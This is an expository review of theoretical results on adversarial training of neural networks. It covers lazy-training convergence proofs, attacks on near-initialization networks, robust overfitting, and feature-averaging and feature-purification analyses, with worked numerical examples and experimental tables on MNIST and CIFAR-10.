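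Cheng and colleagues nevertheless apply their theorems to ten earlier findings about adversarial training. They suggest that robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, happens because the number of unconfident examples shrinks as the network improves, and training then fits the few that remain. They suggest that stopping early helps for the same reason. They attribute gradient masking, a failure in which a network's gradients become too small for attacks to use, to over-confident predictions on easy examples. These conjectures are reasonable, but the paper has no experiments testing any of them, and most depend on the exponential imbalance that cancels once the attack normalises its steps.

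Later work has mostly borrowed the formulas. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) uses the same expression for step t, α(I + αH)^(t−1) g, to study why some adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for. It drops the normalisation, on the grounds that the step size is nearly constant with many small steps. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2022 result as theoretical evidence that adversarial training is difficult, but bases its own method on a different framework that uses the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance.

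Two years later, the same group published a revised account, *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the theory as an "approximate dynamics" of the attack "in a simple setting". They keep the predictions about examples with large gradient norms and about the weight Hessian, and claim that both hold in realistic settings. There still seems to be no independent test that enforces the perturbation budget and uses cross-entropy loss and images harder than MNIST.

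## Proofs for very wide networks whose weights barely move

The formulas in the previous section assume that an attack does not change the gates. For very wide networks, theorists can prove that training changes almost none of the gates. The network is then nearly linear in its weights, which lets them prove that adversarial training converges. These proofs describe networks that stay close to their random starting point, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about what such networks can do.

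### Why width keeps the gates fixed during training

The standard model puts a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum over the m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x)

Each coordinate of wᵣ starts as an independent standard Gaussian, each aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random, and training changes only the hidden weights wᵣ. If every input has length 1, the gradient of f with respect to wᵣ, which is aᵣ gᵣ(x) x/√m, has length at most 1/√m. A fixed amount of training therefore moves each neuron's weights by at most R/√m, where R does not depend on the width. This changes each neuron's contribution to the output by at most R/m, so the m neurons together can change the output by an amount of order R.

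A neuron's input wᵣ·x starts as a standard Gaussian, and training can shift it by at most R/√m. Its gate can flip only if the input started within R/√m of zero, which has a probability of about 0.8R/√m. With R = 10, at most about 8% of the gates can flip in a network of 10,000 neurons (800 gates), and at most about 0.8% in a network of a million (8,000 gates). The number of gates that can flip grows like √m, but each flip changes the output little because the neuron's input is close to zero before and after it. In total, the flips change the output by at most about 0.8R²/√m.

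For a given input, the trained network is therefore close to

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ gᵣ⁰(x) (wᵣ − wᵣ⁰)·x

where the superscript 0 marks values at the start of training and f₀ is the random function that the network computes then. This is lazy training. A training step on an example x′ changes the prediction at x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the share of neurons active at both x and x′)

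which is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of this network. With the gates fixed, K is fixed too, and training becomes a kernel method whose measure of similarity between inputs was settled before training began.

In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) measured how the number of flips depends on width. They trained only the biases, without an adversary, on 30 inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions. In that setting, an input affects training only through its activation pattern, so between flips training is exactly a least-squares problem with the patterns as features.

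| Width | Gates flipped per training input | Share of gates | Difference from the fixed-gate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The count grew as the width m to the power 0.48 and the share fell as m to the power −0.52, close to the predicted √m and 1/√m. The task is tiny and the weights never move, so these numbers won't transfer to image classifiers.

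### Attacks still flip gates, at any width

An attack changes the input, not the weights. It changes the input of neuron r by wᵣ·δ, which is Gaussian with a typical size equal to the length of δ, regardless of the number of neurons. The probability that a random neuron's boundary separates two inputs is the angle between them divided by π. A perturbation of length 0.1 that keeps x on the unit sphere therefore flips about 3.2% of the gates, whether the network has 10,000 neurons or a million. In the larger network, that is four times as many gates as training could flip in the example above.

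So lazy training freezes the gates during training, but the attack can still change them by perturbing the input. The linear approximation still holds at the perturbed input, with gates gᵣ⁰(x + δ) instead of gᵣ⁰(x).

This creates extra work for a proof about adversarial training. The usual argument shows that the approximation is good at any one input with high probability over the random starting weights. An attacker chooses the input after seeing the weights, and could pick one of the rare inputs at which the approximation fails. The proof has to cover all of them at once. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, did this in three steps:

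1. They lay a fine grid over the set of possible inputs. In d dimensions the grid needs on the order of exp(d log m) points.
2. They bound the probability that the approximation fails at a grid point, and multiply it by the number of points. The bound from earlier work on ordinary training was too weak for this, and would have required a width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues proved a failure probability of order exp(−m^(1/3)), which beats the number of grid points once m^(1/3) exceeds d log m.
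3. They show that neither the network nor its approximation changes much between neighbouring grid points. This is awkward because the approximation jumps whenever a gate flips.

The required width is polynomial in d but large. With every constant set to 1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the condition in the second step alone requires about 10¹³ neurons.

### Convergence relative to the attack used in training

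Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, gave the first convergence proof of this kind. Let A be the attack that training uses. It can be FGSM, PGD or any other rule that returns an allowed input, including the rule that changes nothing. The surrogate loss L_A(W) is the average training loss at the points that A returns when it attacks the network with weights W. The worst-case loss L\*(W) is the average at the worst allowed points. The theorem states that after enough steps

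min over t of L_A(Wₜ) ≤ min over W in B(R) of L\*(W) + ε

where Wₜ are the weights at step t and B(R) is a ball of size R around the starting weights. (Here ε is the accuracy of the optimisation, not the perturbation budget.)

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the attack perturbs the inputs, and gradient descent takes a step on the loss at the perturbed inputs. Because the network is almost linear in its weights, this loss is almost convex in the weights for fixed perturbed inputs. On a sequence of convex losses, gradient descent does nearly as well on average as any fixed W in the ball, however the losses are chosen. The guarantee therefore holds even for an attack such as PGD, whose output can jump when the weights change slightly. The perturbations in each round are chosen against the current weights Wₜ, so the loss of the fixed W on them is at most its worst-case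 loss L\*(W).

Because of that last step, the right side of the inequality uses the true worst case, while the left side uses only the attack from training. If A is FGSM, the theorem guarantees a low loss against FGSM but not against PGD. It therefore doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones.

Gao and colleagues proved two versions. The version for ReLU networks with H trained hidden layers requires a width of at least order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least order d², and the algorithm must project the weights back into the ball after every step. Doubling the depth multiplies the first bound by 65,536, and they acknowledge that depth can only hurt in this analysis. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, a width of order R⁴/ε² is enough without projection.

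Neither version shows that the loss becomes small, because even the best network in the ball might have a large loss. To guarantee a small loss, Gao and colleagues assume that some function built from the kernel fits every training label at every allowed perturbation. A wide enough network can then approximate that function within a ball whose size R depends on the data, the perturbations and ε. The assumption is reasonable when the kernel is universal, meaning it can approximate any continuous function. But R can be very large, and in the case they worked out explicitly, with a squared ReLU, the required width grows like (1/ε) to a power proportional to d.

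Gao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on capacity that does not depend on lazy training. They measured capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labels on any n points has a VC dimension of at least n, and some classes of networks do this with a VC dimension of order n log n. If the class must also keep each label constant within a ball around its point, with the balls disjoint, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, nd is about 47 million. This supports the observation that robust training needs larger networks. But the bound applies to classes that can handle every arrangement of points and every labelling, while a real data set is a single arrangement with labels that follow a pattern.

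### From exponential to polynomial width

Zhang and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on d for ordinary ReLU networks, without projection. Their main change was to replace the assumption about a robust kernel function with one about the data. Suppose that every two training inputs are at least δ apart and that the attack can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ρ. Their measure of separation, γ, is then at most δ(δ − 2ρ). They proved that adversarial training reaches a surrogate loss of ε if the width is at least a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), where n is the number of examples.

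They construct the robust network explicitly. The target function is

f\*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x)

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x lies within ρ of xᵢ and close to 0 when x lies near any other training input. Each training example thus gets a bump that covers its whole ball, and f\* returns the right label throughout. A polynomial of degree (24/γ) ln(48n/ε) is enough, and a network near its random start can imitate it.

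The degree does not depend on d, so the proof avoids an exponential dependence on d. Instead, the required width grows exponentially with 1/γ, where γ is the separation. This comes from the proof's bound on the coefficients of q, which is about (48n/ε) to the power 100/γ. For 50,000 random inputs, a budget of 1/20 and ε = 0.1, that bound has more than 500 digits. Zhang and colleagues list the exponential dependence on 1/γ as an open problem, and note that their width does not reduce to the one for ordinary training as ρ goes to zero.

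Both convergence results concern only the training loss, so they don't rule out a network that puts a separate bump on every training example and learns nothing about new ones.

### Every network close enough to a random start is easy to attack

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved a result that seems to contradict the convergence theorems. They consider all versions of the two-layer ReLU network above in which each neuron's hidden weights are within C₀/√m of their starting values, where C₀ is a constant. For inputs on the unit sphere, a single gradient step of length of order 1/√d flips the prediction with high probability. As a corollary, every network in this set has a robust test error of at least 90% at a budget of about that size, whatever the data distribution. The result holds for all these networks at once, whether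 adversarial or ordinary training produced them.

The proof compares the size of f with its slope:

- The output f(x) is of order 1. The random start contributes an amount of order 1, and training can add only about C₀.
- The gradient of f with respect to x has length at least √d/4. The random start supplies this slope, and weights that move so little cannot cancel it.
- The gradient changes by much less than √d within a distance of order 1/√d from x. The attack does flip gates, but their combined effect is too small to bend the function back.

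When the gradient has norm of order √d, moving the input a distance of order 1/√d against it lowers the output by a constant, which is enough to change the output's sign.

The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST's 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 9 million neurons and the upper limit is about 141 times the constant. If the constant were 1, the upper limit would exceed the lower one only for inputs with more than about three million coordinates. The theorem is therefore about very high dimensions, and the evidence at ordinary sizes comes from experiments.

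The experiments agree well with the theory. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. Test error was below 1%, and the smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank like 1/√d. They then ran adversarial training with PGD, projecting the weights back into the allowed set after every step. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy dropped to zero at perturbation budgets slightly above 5/√d.

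### How the attack result fits with the convergence theorems

The three results differ in almost every condition. The table gives neuron movements on a scale where each weight starts as a standard Gaussian.

| | Gao and colleagues, two-layer case | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output | Exactly 0 | Shrinks to 0 with width | Random, of order 1 |
| Perturbations | Any sets that do not overlap for different labels | ℓ2 length up to ρ | ℓ2 length of order 1/√d |
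| Data | Training set with an assumed robust kernel function | Training set with separated inputs | Any distribution on the unit sphere |
| Movement per neuron | Typically up to R/√m, where R may be exponential in d | Up to R/m^(1/6) | Up to C₀/√m, with C₀ constant |
| Conclusion | Low training loss under the attack used | Low training loss under the attack used | High robust test error |

Wang and colleagues argue that their theorem may show the assumption of Gao and colleagues to be incorrect, if one ignores "potentially unimportant" differences such as the starting weights. That difference turns out to be important. Gao and colleagues start the neurons in pairs with equal hidden weights w and opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels. Now pick any direction u and move the positive neuron of each pair by a tiny amount s along u and the negative one by s against it. The pair's output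 becomes proportional to

ReLU(w·x + s u·x) − ReLU(w·x − s u·x)

which is never negative when u·x is positive and never positive when u·x is negative. The whole network then classifies inputs exactly as the linear classifier u·x does, however small s is. If a linear classifier separates the data with a wide margin, a paired network can be robust after an arbitrarily small movement.

The vulnerability that Wang and colleagues found therefore comes from the random function f₀, which lazy training never removes. When d is 784, f₀ has a slope of about √(d/2), or 20, and a typical value of 0.7. With C₀ = 10, training can add at most about 5 to the output, so a perturbation of length around 0.3 can cancel the output. The measured threshold, 5/√d, is 0.18. The networks of Zhang and colleagues avoid this vulnerability because their output weights are so small that f₀ vanishes as the width grows,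 and because their neurons may move further by a factor of order m^(1/3).

This reading also fits another experiment. At 784 pixels and a budget of 0.2, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training failed completely when each neuron could move by less than about 25/√m, and produced networks completely robust to PGD when neurons could move slightly farther. The learned part of the function should overcome the random part when C₀ is comparable to √d, which is 28 here. They did not vary d in this test, so the match may be a coincidence.

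For 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79 and a starting weight vector has a length of about 28, so the weights in the robust networks moved by only about 3% of their length. But a neuron's input starts with a typical size of 1, so a movement of 0.79 in the right direction could flip up to 57% of the gates. Weights can therefore move by a small fraction of their length and still be well outside the regime in which the gates stay fixed.

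### Fixed-kernel accounts of robust overfitting

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, use the same linearisation to study why robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. They replace the perturbation budget with an attack that follows the gradient for a fixed time at an adjustable rate, because the budget's hard boundary is difficult to handle in continuous time.

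With squared loss and infinite width, the path of training has a closed form. Let X stand for all the training inputs together, y for their labels, and K for the kernel. In ordinary training the average prediction at time t, over random starting weights, is

K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X, X) t)) y

Adversarial training replaces t with a diagonal matrix that has one entry per training example. The entry for example i is the integral over training time of exp(κᵢηᵢS), where κᵢ is the squared length of the input gradient at xᵢ, ηᵢ is the rate of the attack and S is its duration. Each example in effect has its own clock. If κᵢηᵢS is 1, the clock runs 2.7 times faster than in ordinary training, and if it is 2, 7.4 times faster. (The exponential is the same one that Cheng and colleagues derived.)

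As t goes to infinity, so does every clock. The exponential term then vanishes, and the prediction becomes the one that ordinary training reaches. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration". In their account, adversarial training gains robustness only before it reaches this limit, and early stopping helps because it preserves that gain.

The argument has a weakness at the start of training. For a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, the infinite-width value of κᵢ depends on xᵢ only through its length. If all inputs have the same length and are attacked with the same strength, every example's clock runs at the same rate. Adversarial training then follows the same path as ordinary training, only faster, so there is no extra robustness for early stopping to preserve. Any gain has to come from differences between the clocks, and the theory doesn't explain why those differences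 would favour robustness.

Fu and Wang tested whether any clock settings make the infinite-width predictor robust. They built the predictor from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and chose the settings by adversarial training on 2,000 others. Against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the three-layer version reached 23.5% robust accuracy, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary kernel predictor and 26.9% for an adversarially trained finite network of the same depth. So a fixed kernel can support a fair amount of robustness. The experiment does not show that adversarially training a network's weights would lead to those settings, since Fu and Wang optimised them directly.

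The random-features model also has a fixed kernel. Its hidden weights stay at their random values and only the output layer trains, so training cannot flip the gates, though an attack still can. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived the robust test error of such models after adversarial training, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons grow in proportion, and found that a very large number of neurons can increase it. Fu and Wang describe the pattern as double descent, in which the error does not fall steadily as the model grows. These results concern the end point of training, as do those of *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). That paper extends a proof that models can fit noisy labels, predict well on clean inputs and still be vulnerable to attack, so that it covers lazy two-layer networks.

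### Whether real adversarial training is lazy

The kernel of a finite network can be computed at any point in training to check whether it stays fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150, and computed the kernel on 500 images after every epoch. They measured change as one minus the cosine similarity between successive kernels.

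The kernel went through three stages in both ordinary and adversarial training. It changed quickly for about the first ten epochs, then stayed almost the same until epoch 100. After the learning rate dropped, it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end. The middle stage is lazy in a sense, but the theorems above require the kernel at random initialization to stay fixed, and the kernel that stays fixed here is one the network has already learned. Small changes between successive epochs could also add up over those 90 epochs.

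The last stage of training seems to matter most for robustness. Li and colleagues trained networks on clean images first and switched to adversarial training later. Switching after 100 or 140 epochs gave about the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training throughout, and switching after 140 cut the total training time from 18,000 seconds to 8,900. The kernels from different training methods were nearly the same at the end of the first stage and differed clearly only in the last. Robust overfitting also typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, when the kernel is changing again, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that assumes a fixed kernel.

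An earlier study by Loo and colleagues (2022) followed only the first 100 epochs. According to Li and colleagues, it found that the kernel reaches a different end point under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and does so much faster, and that models built from this kernel inherit robustness. The two studies differ on how early the kernels of robust and ordinary networks diverge. In both studies, the kernel changes a great deal near the start of training, which the lazy regime rules out. A theory of how adversarial training produces robust networks therefore has to let the hidden weights move far enough to learn features.

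## Proofs on artificial data about which features are learned

In a proof about feature learning, the theorist picks a set of directions in input space, decides which of them indicate the label, and builds artificial examples from those directions plus noise. A two-layer network is trained on the examples from very small random weights, and the proof tracks the inner product of each hidden neuron's weight vector with each direction. A neuron whose weight vector ends up nearly parallel to one direction has learned that feature. If the vector ends up as a blend of several directions, the proof gives the proportions, which can usually be used to find a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an example.

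The small initialization keeps the network out of lazy training. Weights that begin near zero have to grow many times over before the loss falls, so their final directions come mostly from the data. The random initialization can still determine which feature a given neuron learns.

### Ordinary training blends the features of a class

The simplest data of this kind come in clusters. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses k clusters in d dimensions, with orthogonal centres μⱼ of length √d. An example is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has several clusters. Half of the neurons have a fixed positive output weight and the other half a fixed negative one. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the hidden weights and biases.

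They proved that every positive neuron ends up close to the same vector, a multiple λ of Σ μⱼ/d, where the sum runs over all the clusters of the positive class. The negative neurons do the same for their class. The layer then behaves like a layer of two neurons, although it has enough to give each cluster its own.

This averaged network classifies clean examples almost perfectly. An example from a positive cluster gives the positive neurons an input of about λ and the negative neurons an input of about 0. But an attacker can subtract t times each positive centre and add t times each negative centre. If each class has k/2 clusters, the positive input falls by λtk/2 and the negative input rises by the same amount, so the label flips at t = 1/k, where the perturbation has length √(d/k).

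In Li and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with d = 3,072 and k = 10, that length is 17.5. The random noise in each example is about three times as long (55) but does no harm, because a random vector has almost no component along the attack direction.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, had already proved that networks trained on such clusters are fragile, without following the weights over time. They let both layers train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier theorem shows that once the training loss on n examples falls below 1/n, the direction of the weights θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

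minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

At such a point, each hidden weight is a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues showed that every cluster contributes a comparable amount to these sums. As a result, the network predicts well on new examples after training on only about k ln²d examples. For the same reason, an attacker can change its prediction for almost every example x with label y by subtracting y times a multiple of Σ yⱼμⱼ, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. If both classes have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of length O(√(d/k)) is enough. The same vector, up to sign, works across test examples and for every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width.

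Frei and colleagues built a robust network for the same data by giving neuron j the weight 4μⱼ/d and the bias −2, so that each neuron responds only to its own cluster. Flipping this network's prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. In the example with ten clusters, ignoring noise, the attacker has to move the input halfway to a cluster of the other class, a distance of 39 instead of 17.5. The gap between the two networks grows as √k.

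The proof by Frei and colleagues holds for any width and any starting weights that lead to a small loss, but it describes only the limit of infinite training time. The feature-averaging theorem describes the weights after finite training, but it requires exactly orthogonal centres, a fixed output layer, very small starting weights and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰. Averaging also appears in the synthetic experiment, where the dimension is far smaller, so the dimension condition is probably needed only for the proof.

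Li and colleagues also proved that finer labels remove the problem. If the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligns with one centre, and the two-class predictor built from it withstands perturbations of order √d. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, since some networks predict every cluster correctly and are still fragile. In experiments on MNIST (odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10 (five classes against five), ResNet-18 networks trained on ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on two. Neither paper analyses adversarial training, which would put the averaged direction into the training inputs.

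### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, did analyse it, on data that follow a sparse-coding model. An example is

x = Mz + ξ

where the d columns Mⱼ of the matrix M are orthonormal feature directions, z says how much of each feature is present, and ξ is noise. Only about s of the d entries of z are nonzero, with s below √d, and their sizes lie between 1/√s and 1. The label is the sign of w\*·z for a fixed vector w\* whose entries all have similar size.

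The noise can be longer than the signal. A linear classifier then fails even on clean data, because it adds up the noise from all d directions. A ReLU network can do better by using its biases to ignore small inner products. Theirs has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ·x − b)]

Only the hidden weights are trained. The shared bias b rises on a schedule set by hand, which imitates how neurons in real networks respond to fewer inputs as training goes on.

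After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of the form (up to scale and constants)

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (s/d) Σ w\*ⱼ′ Mⱼ′

where the sum runs over all the other features j′. The first term is a pure feature. The second is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, a trace of every other feature at once.

An example with d = 10,000 and s = 30 shows why so small a term matters. It sets every unspecified constant to 1, ignores the biases, and gives each feature one neuron. Each foreign feature then enters a weight with a coefficient of 0.003, and the whole mixture has length 0.3, compared with 1 for the pure part. On a clean example, about 30 neurons are active, and their mixtures together change the score by only 9%. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance of 1/√30 = 0.18 in the direction −y Mw\*. The mixture lowers the input of each active neuron by 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.055. Across 30 neurons,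 this lowers the score by 1.6, more than a typical clean score of about 1. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would lower the score by about 0.05.

The attack direction depends on the data and the label but not on the network. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

### How the purification proof works

The proof has three stages:

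1. Near the random start, each neuron is slightly better aligned with some features than with others. If the network has a few more neurons than features (d^1.01 is enough), then for every feature at least one neuron is unusually well aligned with that feature and no other. The rising bias silences neurons on inputs to which they respond weakly, so this alignment grows faster than the rest. Accuracy stays near 50% throughout, but the gates change almost completely, which the lazy regime excludes.
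2. Once the neurons have specialised, the loss falls and the mixtures build up. The gradient step for a neuron, measured along Mw\*, is an average of terms proportional to y(w\*·z). None of these can be negative, because y is the sign of w\*·z. Every step therefore adds a little of Mw\* to the weight. This happens even to a neuron that starts as a pure feature.
3. Adversarial training continues from the trained network. Clean inputs barely touch the mixtures, so ordinary gradient descent has no reason to remove them. Attacked inputs correlate with them strongly, and gradient descent on those inputs takes them out.

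The third stage changes the weights very little. As d grows, the total squared change becomes a vanishing fraction of the weights' total squared length. Yet this stage raises robust accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100% for perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√s. No classifier can be robust on these data to perturbations of a larger order than 1/√s.

The guarantee holds against every perturbation of that ℓ2 length, even when training uses only the one-step fast gradient method. It is much stronger than the convergence theorems for very wide networks, which bound the loss only under the attack used in training. However, it does not describe real single-step training, which can end in catastrophic overfitting.

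Allen-Zhu and Li proved that lazy networks cannot match this robustness. They considered a noise-free version of the data, which a linear classifier can separate. On this data, every predictor built from the fixed tangent-kernel features of polynomially many neurons has a robust error of about 50% or more, under ℓ∞ perturbations far smaller than those the trained network withstands. Such predictors cannot zero out thousands of tiny signals. This agrees with the attack theorem for lazy networks, but the cause is different because the predictor here may use any weights for its kernel features.

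### The CIFAR-10 evidence for purification

Starting adversarial training from a trained network is unusual in practice, so Allen-Zhu and Li checked whether it matters. They trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 against four attacks. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. (The ℓ2 attacks also add random noise to the image.)

| Training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 |
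|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, random start | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 42.3% (64.3%) |
| Adversarial, ordinary-trained start | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) | 60.0% (79.2%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The initial weights make almost no difference to robust accuracy. This removes one objection to the set-up, but it does not show that the weights move only slightly during training.

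They studied one layer at a time. They trained ResNet-34 adversarially for 50 epochs, froze the layers below the chosen one, and reset the chosen layer and everything above it to random values. They then trained the reset layers for 50 epochs on clean images and afterwards on attacked ones. After the clean stage, the network had 0% robust accuracy, even with frozen robust layers below. A neuron's weights before and after the adversarial stage were strongly correlated with each other, but nearly uncorrelated with its random initial weights.

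The adversarial stage was stopped as soon as its accuracy matched that of the first stage, because weight decay can let neurons drift and even swap roles during longer training. This choice favours the result, so the experiment shows that a small change is enough to restore robustness, but not that adversarial training in general makes only small changes.

The evidence for density is more direct. Allen-Zhu and Li reconstructed 100 images as sparse combinations of first-layer weights, and needed fewer weights when these came from an adversarially trained network. They also reconstructed adversarial perturbations from the weights of robust networks. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network needed many more weights than those that fool a robust one, as the theory predicts if adversarial training removes the dense directions.

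### Strong features in few places, weak features in many

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024; ICLR 2025) builds the fragility into the data instead. Each input consists of P patches, like the small regions of an image that a convolutional filter scans. Each class has two orthogonal feature directions, a robust one u and a non-robust one v. A few patches contain αu plus noise, and the rest contain βv plus noise.

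Robust features in the data are much stronger than non-robust ones (α is far larger than β), but they are sparse enough that the sum of α^τ over the robust patches is far smaller than the sum of β^τ over the others, for some power τ of at least 3. The ℓ∞ budget ε lies between the two strengths, so an attack can erase the non-robust feature v from a patch but can only weaken the robust feature u. Li and Li compare u to a cat's ears, which fill a few patches, and v to texture that looks like noise to a person.

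The network has m filters per class, and the score of class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ̃(wᵢᵣ·xₚ)

where σ̃ is a smoothed ReLU. It is 0 for negative inputs, z³/(3ϱ²) for inputs z between 0 and a small threshold ϱ, and a straight line of slope 1 above that. Each filter stays close to Au + Bv for its class, so the proof only has to follow the two numbers A and B.

Li and Li proved that under ordinary training, the network fits the training set and classifies new examples almost perfectly, but B becomes large while A stays tiny. An attack can exploit this by adding −βv_y + εv_y′ to each non-robust patch, which replaces its fragile feature with that of another class y′. This fools the network on almost every example, without changing the robust patches or using any knowledge of the network.

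For adversarial training, they generated perturbations with a single gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class, clipped to the budget. They proved that the trained network is dominated by A and classifies almost every new example correctly under every allowed perturbation. A network that relied on v could also have fitted the clean data perfectly, so the attack changes which of the two solutions training reaches.

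### One filter under attack

In Li and Li's simulations, one patch contains 2u, fifteen patches contain v, the threshold ϱ is 1, the budget is 1.2 and the attack's step size is 1,000. A small example uses these settings with a single filter w = Au + Bv and leaves out the noise.

In ordinary training, the robust patch gives the filter an input of 2A, where the smoothed ReLU has slope (2A)², so the patch increases A at a rate proportional to (2A)² × 2 = 8A². The fifteen other patches increase B at a rate proportional to 15B². Because these rates depend on the squares of the weights, B's modest advantage grows quickly. If A and B both start at 0.01, A is only 0.019 when B reaches 0.1.

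The attack on a non-robust patch subtracts 1,000B³ from its coefficient of 1. On the robust patch, it subtracts 4,000A³ from the coefficient of 2, but never more than the budget of 1.2. The table gives the resulting growth rates without their common factor.

| A | B | Growth of A, ordinary | Growth of B, ordinary | Growth of A, adversarial | Growth of B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |
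| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.038 | 0.0030 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.15 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0 |

At first the attack does nothing, because it follows the gradient of a network that has hardly learned anything. Once B, the non-robust component, reaches 0.1, the attack removes v from every patch, and B stops growing but does not shrink. A keeps growing, though more slowly than it would on clean data, because the attack always leaves at least 0.8 of the feature in the robust patch.

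The calculation follows the paper's lemma, which tracks only how the attack weakens the feature already present in a patch. But the attack also pushes the robust patch against v, because the filter responds to v. In a single filter with B = 0.1, this push would make the filter output zero on its robust patch once A reached about 0.04, and A would stop growing. With many filters, the largest A and the largest B usually start in different filters, so the result probably still holds.

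### Tests on synthetic and real images

With 100 filters per class and two classes, the simulation behaved as the lemma predicts. Ordinary training learned mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training did too at first, reaching perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, the robust features began to grow and robust accuracy rose. The theorem requires a much larger gap between feature strengths than the 2 and 1 used here, so the effect does not need an extreme gap.

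Real images have no labelled feature directions, so Li and Li built substitutes. They optimised new images until a trained network gave them nearly the same internal representation as the originals. They called the features non-robust if that network had ordinary training and robust if it had adversarial training. They then trained new networks and measured their accuracy on both kinds of image. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

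| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.6% | 0.04% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.8% | 0.16% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
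| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

Every comparison goes in the predicted direction, but the test is partly circular. An image rebuilt from an adversarially trained network contains whatever such networks respond to, so it isn't surprising that another adversarially trained network recognises it better.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on non-robust features to about chance level, and raised accuracy on robust features by less than seven points. A network given ordinary training had already learned most of what the robust images contain, whereas in the theorem, such a network learns almost none of the robust features.

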